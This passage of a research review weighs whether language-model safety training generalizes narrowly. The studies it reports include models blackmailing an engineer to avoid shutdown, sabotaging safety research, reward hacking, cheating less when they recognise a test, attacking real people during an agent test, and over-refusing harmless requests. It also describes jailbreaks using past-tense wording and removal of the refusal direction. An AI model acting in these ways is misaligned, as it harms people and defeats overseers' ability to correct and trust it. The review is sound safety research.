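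If the hypothesis is right, HOT's assumption that protection is local needs a different definition of distance. A firebreak protects the trees beside it, and the planter can see on a map which trees those are. In a language model, which requests are close to each other depends on representations the model learned in training, which developers did not design. Refusal training can therefore work in a language the developers left out of it and still fail when a request changes tense.

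The transfer between languages is a more serious problem for the resource model, which allocates protection by expected frequency. The 16 untrained languages received none of the training examples, yet they ended up almost as well protected as the others. HOT's supporters could redraw the classes so that all languages share one class and each tense has its own. But they would then need a theory of how models generalize to decide where the boundaries lie, and that theory would provide most of the explanation.

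### Over-refusal as the price of protection

Safety training that carries over to unfamiliar harmful requests can also make a model refuse harmless ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. Its refusal rate on that topic rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three benchmarks that cover much broader kinds of harm, its average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones also rose, from 2% to 74%. The model may therefore have seemed safer on the broader benchmarks largely because it had become reluctant to answer in general.

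In a separate run, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless requests written as close counterparts of the harmful ones, on the same topics but with a different purpose. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. Over-refusal on the harmless side fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while proper refusals on the harmful side fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model thus answered about seven more harmless requests for each additional harmful one that it failed to refuse. (The evidence covers a single topic and mostly a single model.)

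HOT predicts a trade-off for protection, but so does any account in which a model can't perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of the improvements fit HOT less well because they removed most of the over-refusal with little loss of protection. A highly optimized design should already have made the best use of its resources, so removing that much over-refusal should have weakened protection considerably.

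Other experiments also trace much of the price to the choice of training data:

- Xue and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model on refusals together with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, and it then refused 96% of a set of grade-school math problems. When they replaced the general examples with 248 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones, it refused 1%. Attack success on one benchmark was 8% instead of 1%, though it had been 86% before any refusal training.
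- *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training answers that contain an explicit statement of refusal with answers that give only the reasons. In four families of models, the reasons alone led to substantially less over-refusal, and the models still answered few harmful requests.

Better data doesn't entirely prevent over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on refusals of past-tense requests and cut the attack's success rate from 51% to zero, but over-refusal on a difficult benchmark rose from 12.9% to 98.5%. Their own method, which adjusts the attention heads involved in the failure before retraining the model, resulted in 8% attack success and 70.5% over-refusal.

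The multilingual training had milder side effects. Averaged over languages other than English, over-refusal fell from 10.3% to 6.3% for Apertus, but rose from 4.5% to 5.3% for Llama and from 2.7% to 19.8% for Olmo. Llama also lost some general ability, with its score on a set of math problems falling from 84.0% to 68.5%. The over-refusal figures may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked requests as harmless.

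### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them recognize harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. The first ones still often complied with harmful requests put in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found attack success rates of 78% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 84% for o1-mini, although the answers often contained less useful detail than those of earlier models.

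The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from requests whose harmful purpose emerges only when the model combines several fragments. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 72% of such requests at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In most of its failures at low effort, the model combined the fragments correctly but did not recognize the result as harmful. Extra reasoning steps are useful here because the model has to work out that the request is harmful.

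Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, found that Qwen3-8B refused fewer harmful requests under several known attacks when its reasoning was switched on. It refused nearly all direct requests either way, but turning reasoning on lowered its refusal rate from 92% to 57% under one attack and from 86% to 73% under a persuasion-based attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the growing chain of reasoning, which draws the model's attention away from the original request.

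The loss of safety on unexpected requests looks more like a side effect of using reasoning to improve performance on tasks such as mathematics than the result of optimizing against expected harms. Reasoning left the model strong on expected requests and newly weak on unexpected ones, which resembles the HOT pattern. But the model already refused nearly all direct requests without reasoning, so reasoning did not add protection on those requests in exchange for the loss on unexpected ones.

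Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause either. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was heading toward a refusal. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the refusal signal stayed high through most of the reasoning and then collapsed just before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. Models with better safety records had little or no collapse, even though they also reasoned at length.

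*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. A classifier given only the model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning predicted refusal with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers). Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it did change the outcome, three models answered more requests of both kinds and one, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both, so none improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

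Models that change course while reasoning don't necessarily become safer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that most frontier models keep their reasoning safe throughout, and that when reasoning turns harmful, the answer is rarely safe. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a general cue to reason before answering didn't consistently reduce over-refusal.

These results differ largely by model family, so they conflict less than they seem to. More reasoning made both gpt-oss models more cautious, but it made Qwen3-8B more permissive in the experiments of Wu and colleagues and of Ri and colleagues. How developers train a model to use its reasoning probably matters more than how long it reasons. The kind of request also matters, because reasoning helps most when the harm is hard to see.

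### Safety training that made a model less safe

Most of the training experiments found no sign that models lost existing protection, a loss that would have favored HOT. Training Qwen3-8B on political requests made it safer on other subjects. When Park and colleagues repaired the past-tense weakness in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates of two other attacks also fell, from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 13%. Over-refusal rose in both cases, so part of the gain probably came from refusing more of everything. However, neither model became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar requests the researchers tried.

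The best evidence for HOT comes from Ri and colleagues, who also applied six published safety-training methods to their four reasoning models. Before this training, GPT-OSS-20B was the most cautious of the four, answering 26.5% of a difficult set of harmful requests and refusing 44.9% of harmless ones. Four of the six methods made it answer more of the harmful requests.

One of these, STAR-1, uses 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. It raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-OSS-20B answered to 71.7% and lowered over-refusal to 14.8%, so the model became more permissive. RAPO, which trains a model to match the depth of its safety reasoning to the risk, raised both rates, to 44.0% and 67.5% respectively. The model became both less safe and less useful, so a trade-off between the two can't explain the result. This decline resembles the loss of general defenses in the ageing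 immune system.

The resemblance holds only if the new training also improved protection against requests like its own examples, but Ri and colleagues did not report results for familiar and unfamiliar requests separately. A simpler possibility is that the new examples disturbed what the model had learned earlier. The two methods that train a model on its own reasoning did not have this effect, leaving harmful answers at 18.8% and 26.4%. This result favors the simpler explanation over HOT, because the outcome seems to depend more on where the examples came from than on how narrowly they were targeted.

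Incomplete generalization already explains the past-tense gap, why it is easy to repair, and why refusal transfers to new languages, provided that we judge similarity by how the model represents requests internally. Over-refusal requires only that models separate harmful from harmless requests imperfectly. Incomplete generalization doesn't fully explain GPT-OSS-20B's losses, but they would support HOT only if the same training had made the model safer on the requests it was designed for.

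## Carrying good behavior into new settings

A harmful request in the past tense or in another language is still a request that the model can answer or refuse. Many models now also work as agents that read email, run programs and take many steps with little supervision, and an agent can do harm that nobody asked for. If protection is as local as HOT assumes, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation should do little to improve its conduct as an agent.

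### Training against a known test

In 2025 Anthropic released a set of tests built on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. Other scenarios give the model an opportunity to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes took these opportunities.

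*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers two possible causes of such behavior. Either safety training or the training that built other abilities might have rewarded it by accident. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from a good deal of science fiction. The paper concludes that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model used no tools. Misbehavior also declined during further reinforcement learning, which it should not have done if that training was the source. And Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

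This diagnosis describes an almost textbook case of incomplete generalization. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the conversational training made the agent worse, though HOT would predict that it did.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehavior by training the model on scenarios very like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to act unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average misbehavior rate on three of the fictional dilemmas only from 22% to 15%.

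Training on improved answers to the same kind of scenario was much more effective. The researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics and openness while it generated these answers, then deleted the instructions before training. The new answers discussed why the tempting option was wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored that option. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

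The researchers then switched to examples in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) helped as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

| Added training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on the fictional dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, right choice only | 30 million | 15% |
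| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehavior fell only to 19%.

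A separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior and did not resemble the training, shows how far each remedy reached. Training on near-copies brought no improvement there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

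HOT predicts a decline on the audit, but Kutasov and colleagues don't describe one. They are concerned that a developer who trains on a test can no longer use it as a measure, because the score improves while the underlying fault remains.

### Changing what a model expects of AI

The same researchers also tried to change a base model's expectations before its later training. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI characters behaving well, then on a modest amount of ordinary conversation. A large and carefully built set of such texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because they cover only the blackmail test and come from a model trained afresh from its base.

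Adding one batch of about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything like it, and many were about something as ordinary as a difficult conversation with a user. The improvement also survived later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories matters, and that any fiction with kind and ethical AI in it might have the same effect.

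Even superficial variety in the training data helped. One experiment added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to conversational safety training in which users made harmful requests. The tools were useless for the requests, and a human was still present throughout, but scores on the fictional dilemmas improved somewhat faster than with plain conversations.

In the resource model, spreading protection more widely leaves less of it for the expected cases. Here the wider training used fewer resources and protected better, so Claude 4's safety training was evidently far from the optimum at which this trade-off begins to apply.

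### From health advice to honest programming

OpenAI researchers tested whether training for good behavior in one subject would produce it in others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes fifteen desirable traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The researchers had a language model turn these traits into realistic conversations in twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering, with criteria for judging each answer. The conversations replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

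The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that were built independently of the new data and covered deception, health advice, cheating and many other topics. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

Those results could reflect overlap between the twelve fields and the tests, so the researchers ran two stricter versions. In one, they removed all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on tests of health and mental health. In the other, the new 5% contained only health conversations. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and did significantly worse on one, with an average gain of 11.3 points. The largest gain the paper highlights was on programming tasks that can't be completed honestly, where the score for not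 cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

Exposure to the right subjects was not enough to improve a model's behavior significantly. In a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits had improved significantly on seven.

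The model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. But where neither model refused, the one trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also matched or exceeded the comparison model in science, mathematics and programming.

The model trained on the traits was also harder to steer into bad behavior. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score on five health tests from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for careful medical advice, so the training had not just made the model ignore instructions. The model trained on the traits also kept more of its good behavior after fine-tuning on bad medical advice than a model that had no reinforcement learning, but ordinary reinforcement learning might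 have had a similar effect.

The new settings may not have been very different from the training setting. Jagadeesh and colleagues concede that a test of deception, a test of cheating at programming and a lesson in truthfulness may all draw on one tendency toward honesty. Before they trained any models, they found some evidence for shared tendencies. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were weakly correlated, and a single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% by chance. If they are right, health advice and programming are closely related for the purposes of training, as English and Basque appeared to be for refusal.

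### When bad behavior spreads

Bad behavior can carry over to new settings in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues review earlier experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and deceive people in matters unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues is more instructive than experiments that deliberately teach a model to misbehave, because those are artificial. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary, the models first read factual material about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that had such flaws, and they reliably learned to exploit them. At about the same point in training, they started to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage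 safety work.

This damage only superficially resembles the kind HOT describes. Optimizing for one thing did make the models worse at another, but the optimization rewarded cheating and was not protecting the models against anything. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could reduce the spread with a variant of inoculation prompting, which instructs a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to do so later without the instruction. Because this remedy changes only how the training is framed, its success suggests that the damage depended on how the model interpreted the cheating, and was not an unavoidable result of getting better at the tasks.

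### Harmful intent and harmful consequences

*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice dangers that the request doesn't mention. It contains 455 innocent-sounding questions, each paired with an image, where following the obvious answer would lead to harm. A model has to look at the scene and work out what would happen next. The failure rates are high because the researchers picked questions that leading models had failed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, missed the danger entirely in 29.7% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 missed it in 34.5%, but in only 1.5% once the researchers had rewritten the questions to make a harmful intent explicit.

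Standard safety training widened this gap in at least one model. Wen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, to prefer safer answers from a published dataset. Its failure rate fell by 38.9 percentage points, from 54.5%, when the intent was explicit, but by only 14.1 points, from 92.3%, when the model had to foresee a consequence. The training helped far more with the kind of danger it covered, as we would expect if it generalized incompletely.

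The newer Qwen3-VL-4B fits HOT better, because training made its foresight worse. Its failure rate was 67.5% before training and rose by 1.5 percentage points after training on one dataset and by 11.2 points after training on another. Training on the second dataset had cut an earlier Qwen model's failure rate by 12.1 points.

But the lost foresight doesn't seem to have come with better protection against expected dangers. Qwen3-VL-4B had little room to improve there, since it missed only 8.1% of the explicitly harmful requests before the extra training. It also became less safe on two other benchmarks, which test for hazards already present in a scene or in the combination of image and question. Since the model got worse at handling both foreseeable and present hazards, poor training examples seem a more likely cause than a trade-off. Wen and colleagues think the model's own judgment was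 already better than the dataset. They found that punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities the training had shifted most, so the model was largely learning a format.

Qwen3-VL-4B already had the ability to foresee harm. Its failure rate dropped to 16.7% without any training when the prompt included a short safety policy for the relevant category of danger. Wen and colleagues then trained the model to judge as it would with the policy in the prompt, and its failure rate without the policy was 5.7%. The 5.7% figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar dangers, because about a quarter of the training examples came from the same process that had produced the benchmark.

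### Tests that models recognize

All of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

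A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if the model acts on it, and there is less evidence about whether it does. Using signs in the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

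*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the effect in a small experiment that added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, while the rate for an earlier version of the model only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

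Narrow training could look broad if a model learned to behave well whenever a situation resembled a test. Such a model might pass dozens of unrelated tests and still misbehave in ordinary use. It would also be the clearest example so far of the HOT pattern, because developers would have optimized for the tests they run and left the model weak everywhere else. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this with 16 tests drawn from real users' conversations. Their model improved on 14 of them, so the gains were not confined to artificial prompts, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set of 53 tests. Test recognition might account for some of the difference, as might differences in what the tests measure.

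The belief that a situation is unreal can also make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and played its part. In a similar incident in July 2026, during one of AISI's own security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. What these models had learned about harm guided their answers in conversation much more reliably than their actions as agents.

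### Training data and the reach of good behavior

Writing for an Anthropic research team in December, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published its successes with advice and stories seven months earlier, so knowing about those methods has evidently not solved the problem.

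In these experiments, the narrowness still seems to come mainly from the training data and from what the training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues used the same method on the same model, and found that training on near-copies of a test produced a narrow improvement while training on advice produced a broad one. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations the same and changed only the reward, the broad improvement disappeared. If narrow transfer were inherent in safety training, these changes should have had much less effect.

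A third group used AI agents to search for training methods that transfer broadly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had the agents devise methods against ten common failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each trial trained a model for only about half an hour. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in longer audits of the model's behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

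One dataset had opposite effects on two generations of Qwen, so data that helps one model may harm another. The successes also come mostly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's work on their own models, and neither company can fully explain them. But for HOT, the direction of the results matters more than their cause. Training on advice gave broader protection than training on near-copies of a test, and it gave at least as much protection on that test.

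## How small changes inside a model affect its safety

The experiments so far changed what a model read or the setting in which it worked. HOT also predicts that a small flaw within a highly optimized structure should cause a large failure, as when a single tree on a firebreak lets a fire cross. In a language model, the flaw could come from suppressing part of its internal activity, rounding its weights slightly, or training it a little more on harmless data. The resulting damage supports HOT only if safety declines more than other abilities do, and declines most in the most heavily optimized models.

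### Refusal along one direction

Researchers can treat a model's internal representation of a token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared the average point for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. They found that refusal in many open models depended largely on the direction between the two averages. When they removed activity along this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added more, the models refused harmless ones.

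In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the test on four open models. Removing the direction raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Six very different jailbreaks also weakened activity along the direction by up to 83%. In one model, restoring the direction during an attack cut the attack's success rate from 82% to zero, while adding a random direction of the same strength left it at 80%.

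Of the findings about language models, this one looks most like a gap in a firebreak. But a stray tree does damage anywhere on a firebreak, whereas this direction was found by searching for the one that mattered most. The finding shows that refusal has a single point of failure, which systems that nobody has optimized can also have.

Controlling directions aren't unique to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds a direction for refusals that models give because they lack the knowledge to answer. Strengthening it generally makes models refuse more.

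Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds that many are quite dissimilar, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The additional directions don't seem to work as backups, since removing one is enough to disable refusal.

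### Quantization and random noise

Disturbances not aimed at safety are a fairer test of HOT. *Aligned but Fragile*, from May 2026, applied several of them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It then gave the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short extra stage meant to make its safety more robust. The table shows how many harmful requests the model answered at each point, and the original model's average accuracy on 11 tests of general ability.

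| Disturbance | General ability, original model | Harmful answers, original model | After more safety training | After the robustness stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Weights and activity rounded to 4 bits | 56.0% | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong noise in the weights | 59.9% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
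| Strong noise in the activity | 56.9% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

The harsher disturbances damaged general ability as well as safety. Rounding both weights and activations lowered the original model's accuracy by 12 points and raised its rate of harmful answers by 15 points. The damage to safety was clearly disproportionate only under the mildest rounding, which doubled the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

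*Aligned but Fragile* attributes the sensitivity to the shape of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. If f(θ) is the safety loss of a model with weights θ, the damage from random noise v of size ρ is

R = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

where E is the average over many random draws. For small amounts of noise, R is about ρ²/2 times the total curvature of the loss around θ. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss and stops where the ground is level. It can therefore settle in a narrow valley, where a small step to either side raises the loss steeply. The robustness stage instead measures the loss at slightly altered weights, so it favors wide valleys. The paper proves that, if the loss is smooth enough, one sufficiently small step of this kind reduces R on average.

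Because this argument isn't specific to safety, the same sensitivity could affect any skill a model learns through ordinary training. The remedy made safety training take about 13% longer and left general ability unchanged, but it usually lowered the rate of harmful answers by only one or two percentage points. The largest drop, from 25.0% to 17.7%, came when weights and activity were both rounded and a different classifier judged the answers. Some of the fragility could therefore be avoided with little extra training time, but most of it remained.

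The preceding 100 steps of ordinary safety training helped much more. They reduced harmful answers under every disturbance, and each disturbance in the table also added fewer harmful answers than it had before this training. HOT predicts that further optimization against expected requests would instead make a model more sensitive.

Quantization can also lower a model's refusal rate without lowering the quality of its text. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized versions of six small models. In nine versions, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine came from two popular 4-bit methods, which produced only 11 of the 45 versions. Formats that kept five or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than three points. Earlier studies disagree about quantization too, and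 *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites one in which moderate quantization may have improved resistance to jailbreaks.

In the versions where Kadadekar measured the refusal direction, it hardly moved, even in some where refusal was badly weakened. So a model can lose its refusal behavior even when this internal structure is still there.

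These results suggest that refusal is more fragile than fluent writing. But a model learns to write from trillions of tokens and to refuse from far fewer, so this comparison can't show whether the fragility comes from optimization or from the smaller training set. A better comparison would be with something else the model learned late in training.

### Refusal lost through harmless training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 versions of eight open models, fine-tuned using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

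Every run had the same number of training steps, but the damage to refusal depended heavily on what the new data taught. Alpaca, a popular collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 standard runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Math problems and medical questions mostly left refusal intact, although the math problems weakened it in one model. If any small change could break refusal, the damage should have been more even across the datasets.

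Cao and colleagues also found that the weakened models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, even though the models were less likely to refuse the harmful ones. They built simple classifiers that read the original models' internal activity, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusal, and to 87% in the others.

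Some of this change was unrelated to safety. A classifier for the length of a request also lost accuracy at the last token before the answer, and its gap shrank to 58% in the weakened versions and 72% in the rest. Harmless fine-tuning evidently disturbs this stage of processing in general. The harmfulness signal tracked refusal much more closely than the length signal, but Cao and colleagues don't claim that its decline caused the weaker refusals.

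A very small amount of training can damage a model's safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate from 6% to 75% and lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 69% to 55%. After such damage, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to zero in both model families tested. Copying the final layer's activity from a safe model into its damaged version restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. The researchers conclude that the damaging training disrupted the link between recognizing harm and refusing but left the recognition intact.

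In the same experiments, Guo and colleagues compared safety with other skills by training models on science questions or news articles, then on the same 100 harmless examples. Llama's science score fell from 91% to 77% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 96% to 91%, much smaller losses than in safety.

The science questions are a weak control, however, because both models scored over 92% before any science training and had clearly learned the subject earlier. The news articles are a better control, at least for Qwen. Training on them raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and training on the harmless examples then lowered it only to 37.9. Qwen therefore kept most of what it had recently learned, while its refusals largely collapsed. This is some evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, although recalling many different facts is very different from giving similar refusals to many requests.

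The method of fine-tuning also affects these losses. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, Llama answered only 2% of harmful requests after the same 100 examples, but 45% after 5,000. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) shows that gentler training settings can prevent much of the forgetting that researchers usually blame on fine-tuning. In one case, gentler settings left a model about one point lower on its new task but nine points higher across a set of older abilities such as programming and general knowledge. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage.

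Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of safety training that came before the harmless examples, which tests HOT more directly. Some models received 256 additional safety examples and others about 10,000. Before the harmless examples, both groups had an attack success rate of zero, compared with 6% to 7% for the original models. The table shows the rates after 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar collection.

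| Model and harmless data | No added safety training | 256 safety examples | About 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In all four comparisons, the models with 256 added examples were safer than the originals before the disturbance and less safe after it, so they resemble HOT systems. But if optimization were the cause, adding 10,000 examples should have made the problem worse, and in three of the four comparisons it left the model safer than the original. Perhaps a small, uniform set of refusals displaces some of the developer's more varied safety training without providing enough to replace it.

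### Comparing refusals with an unrelated sentence

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared refusal with a trained behavior that has nothing to do with safety. They trained Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast. After about 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for requests it had not seen, but it never matched the request-specific answers word for word.

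The two fixed answers, a stock refusal and an unrelated sentence, were about equally unnatural for the model and also required similar changes to it. At the start of training, the gradient (a measure of how strongly a training example changes the weights) was 58.6 for the refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the specific answers.

Zhang and colleagues call such a response an outlier because the original model would rarely have produced it and it hardly varies with the request. One Llama model began half of its replies to harmful requests with the same four words, while the most common opening to its ordinary answers appeared in about 1% of them. A model can learn this behavior as a single crude rule, with little connection to the rest of what it has learned about language. Later training can overwrite that rule without changing much else.

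The experiment matched the two fixed answers on how fast the model learned them. The model would probably also forget them equally fast, but the learning curves can't establish that.

If the account is right, safety training should last longer when the safe answers engage with each request. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on answers that explain why a particular request is harmful, then on 10,000 harmless examples. All three ended up safer than models trained on stock refusals. In Llama-3-8B, the final rate of harmful answers was 61% instead of 80%.

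Most of that advantage existed before the harmless training. The increase in harmful answers during that training was clearly smaller only for Llama-3-8B, at 26 points compared with 38. It was similar for Mistral-7B (60 compared with 63) and slightly larger for Qwen2.5-7B (30 compared with 26). Natural answers therefore made the models safer but did not reliably help them stay safe during the harmless training.

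A second explanation is that safety training uses much less data than pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, so that better predictions mean shorter codes. If the pretraining set is k times as large as the safety set, training on a small third dataset should worsen the model's fit to the safety data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull.

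The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions. It treats the model as learning all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and it assumes that each dataset's contents follow a particular power-law distribution.

The accompanying experiments produced the result closest to HOT fragility. Ji and colleagues trained versions of two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The versions trained on the most examples of safe answers started out safest, deteriorated fastest and finished less safe than the others. In further tests, the initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

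However, the same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. A tendency to write positive reviews doesn't protect a model against anything, so the pattern can't be specific to defenses against expected harm. The second round of training also taught the opposite of the first, which disturbs a model much more than training on harmless data does.

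The result also fits the spring analogy poorly, because a larger safety set corresponds to a stiffer spring, which should stretch less. Guo and colleagues found that 10,000 safety examples usually held up better than 256, which fits the analogy better.

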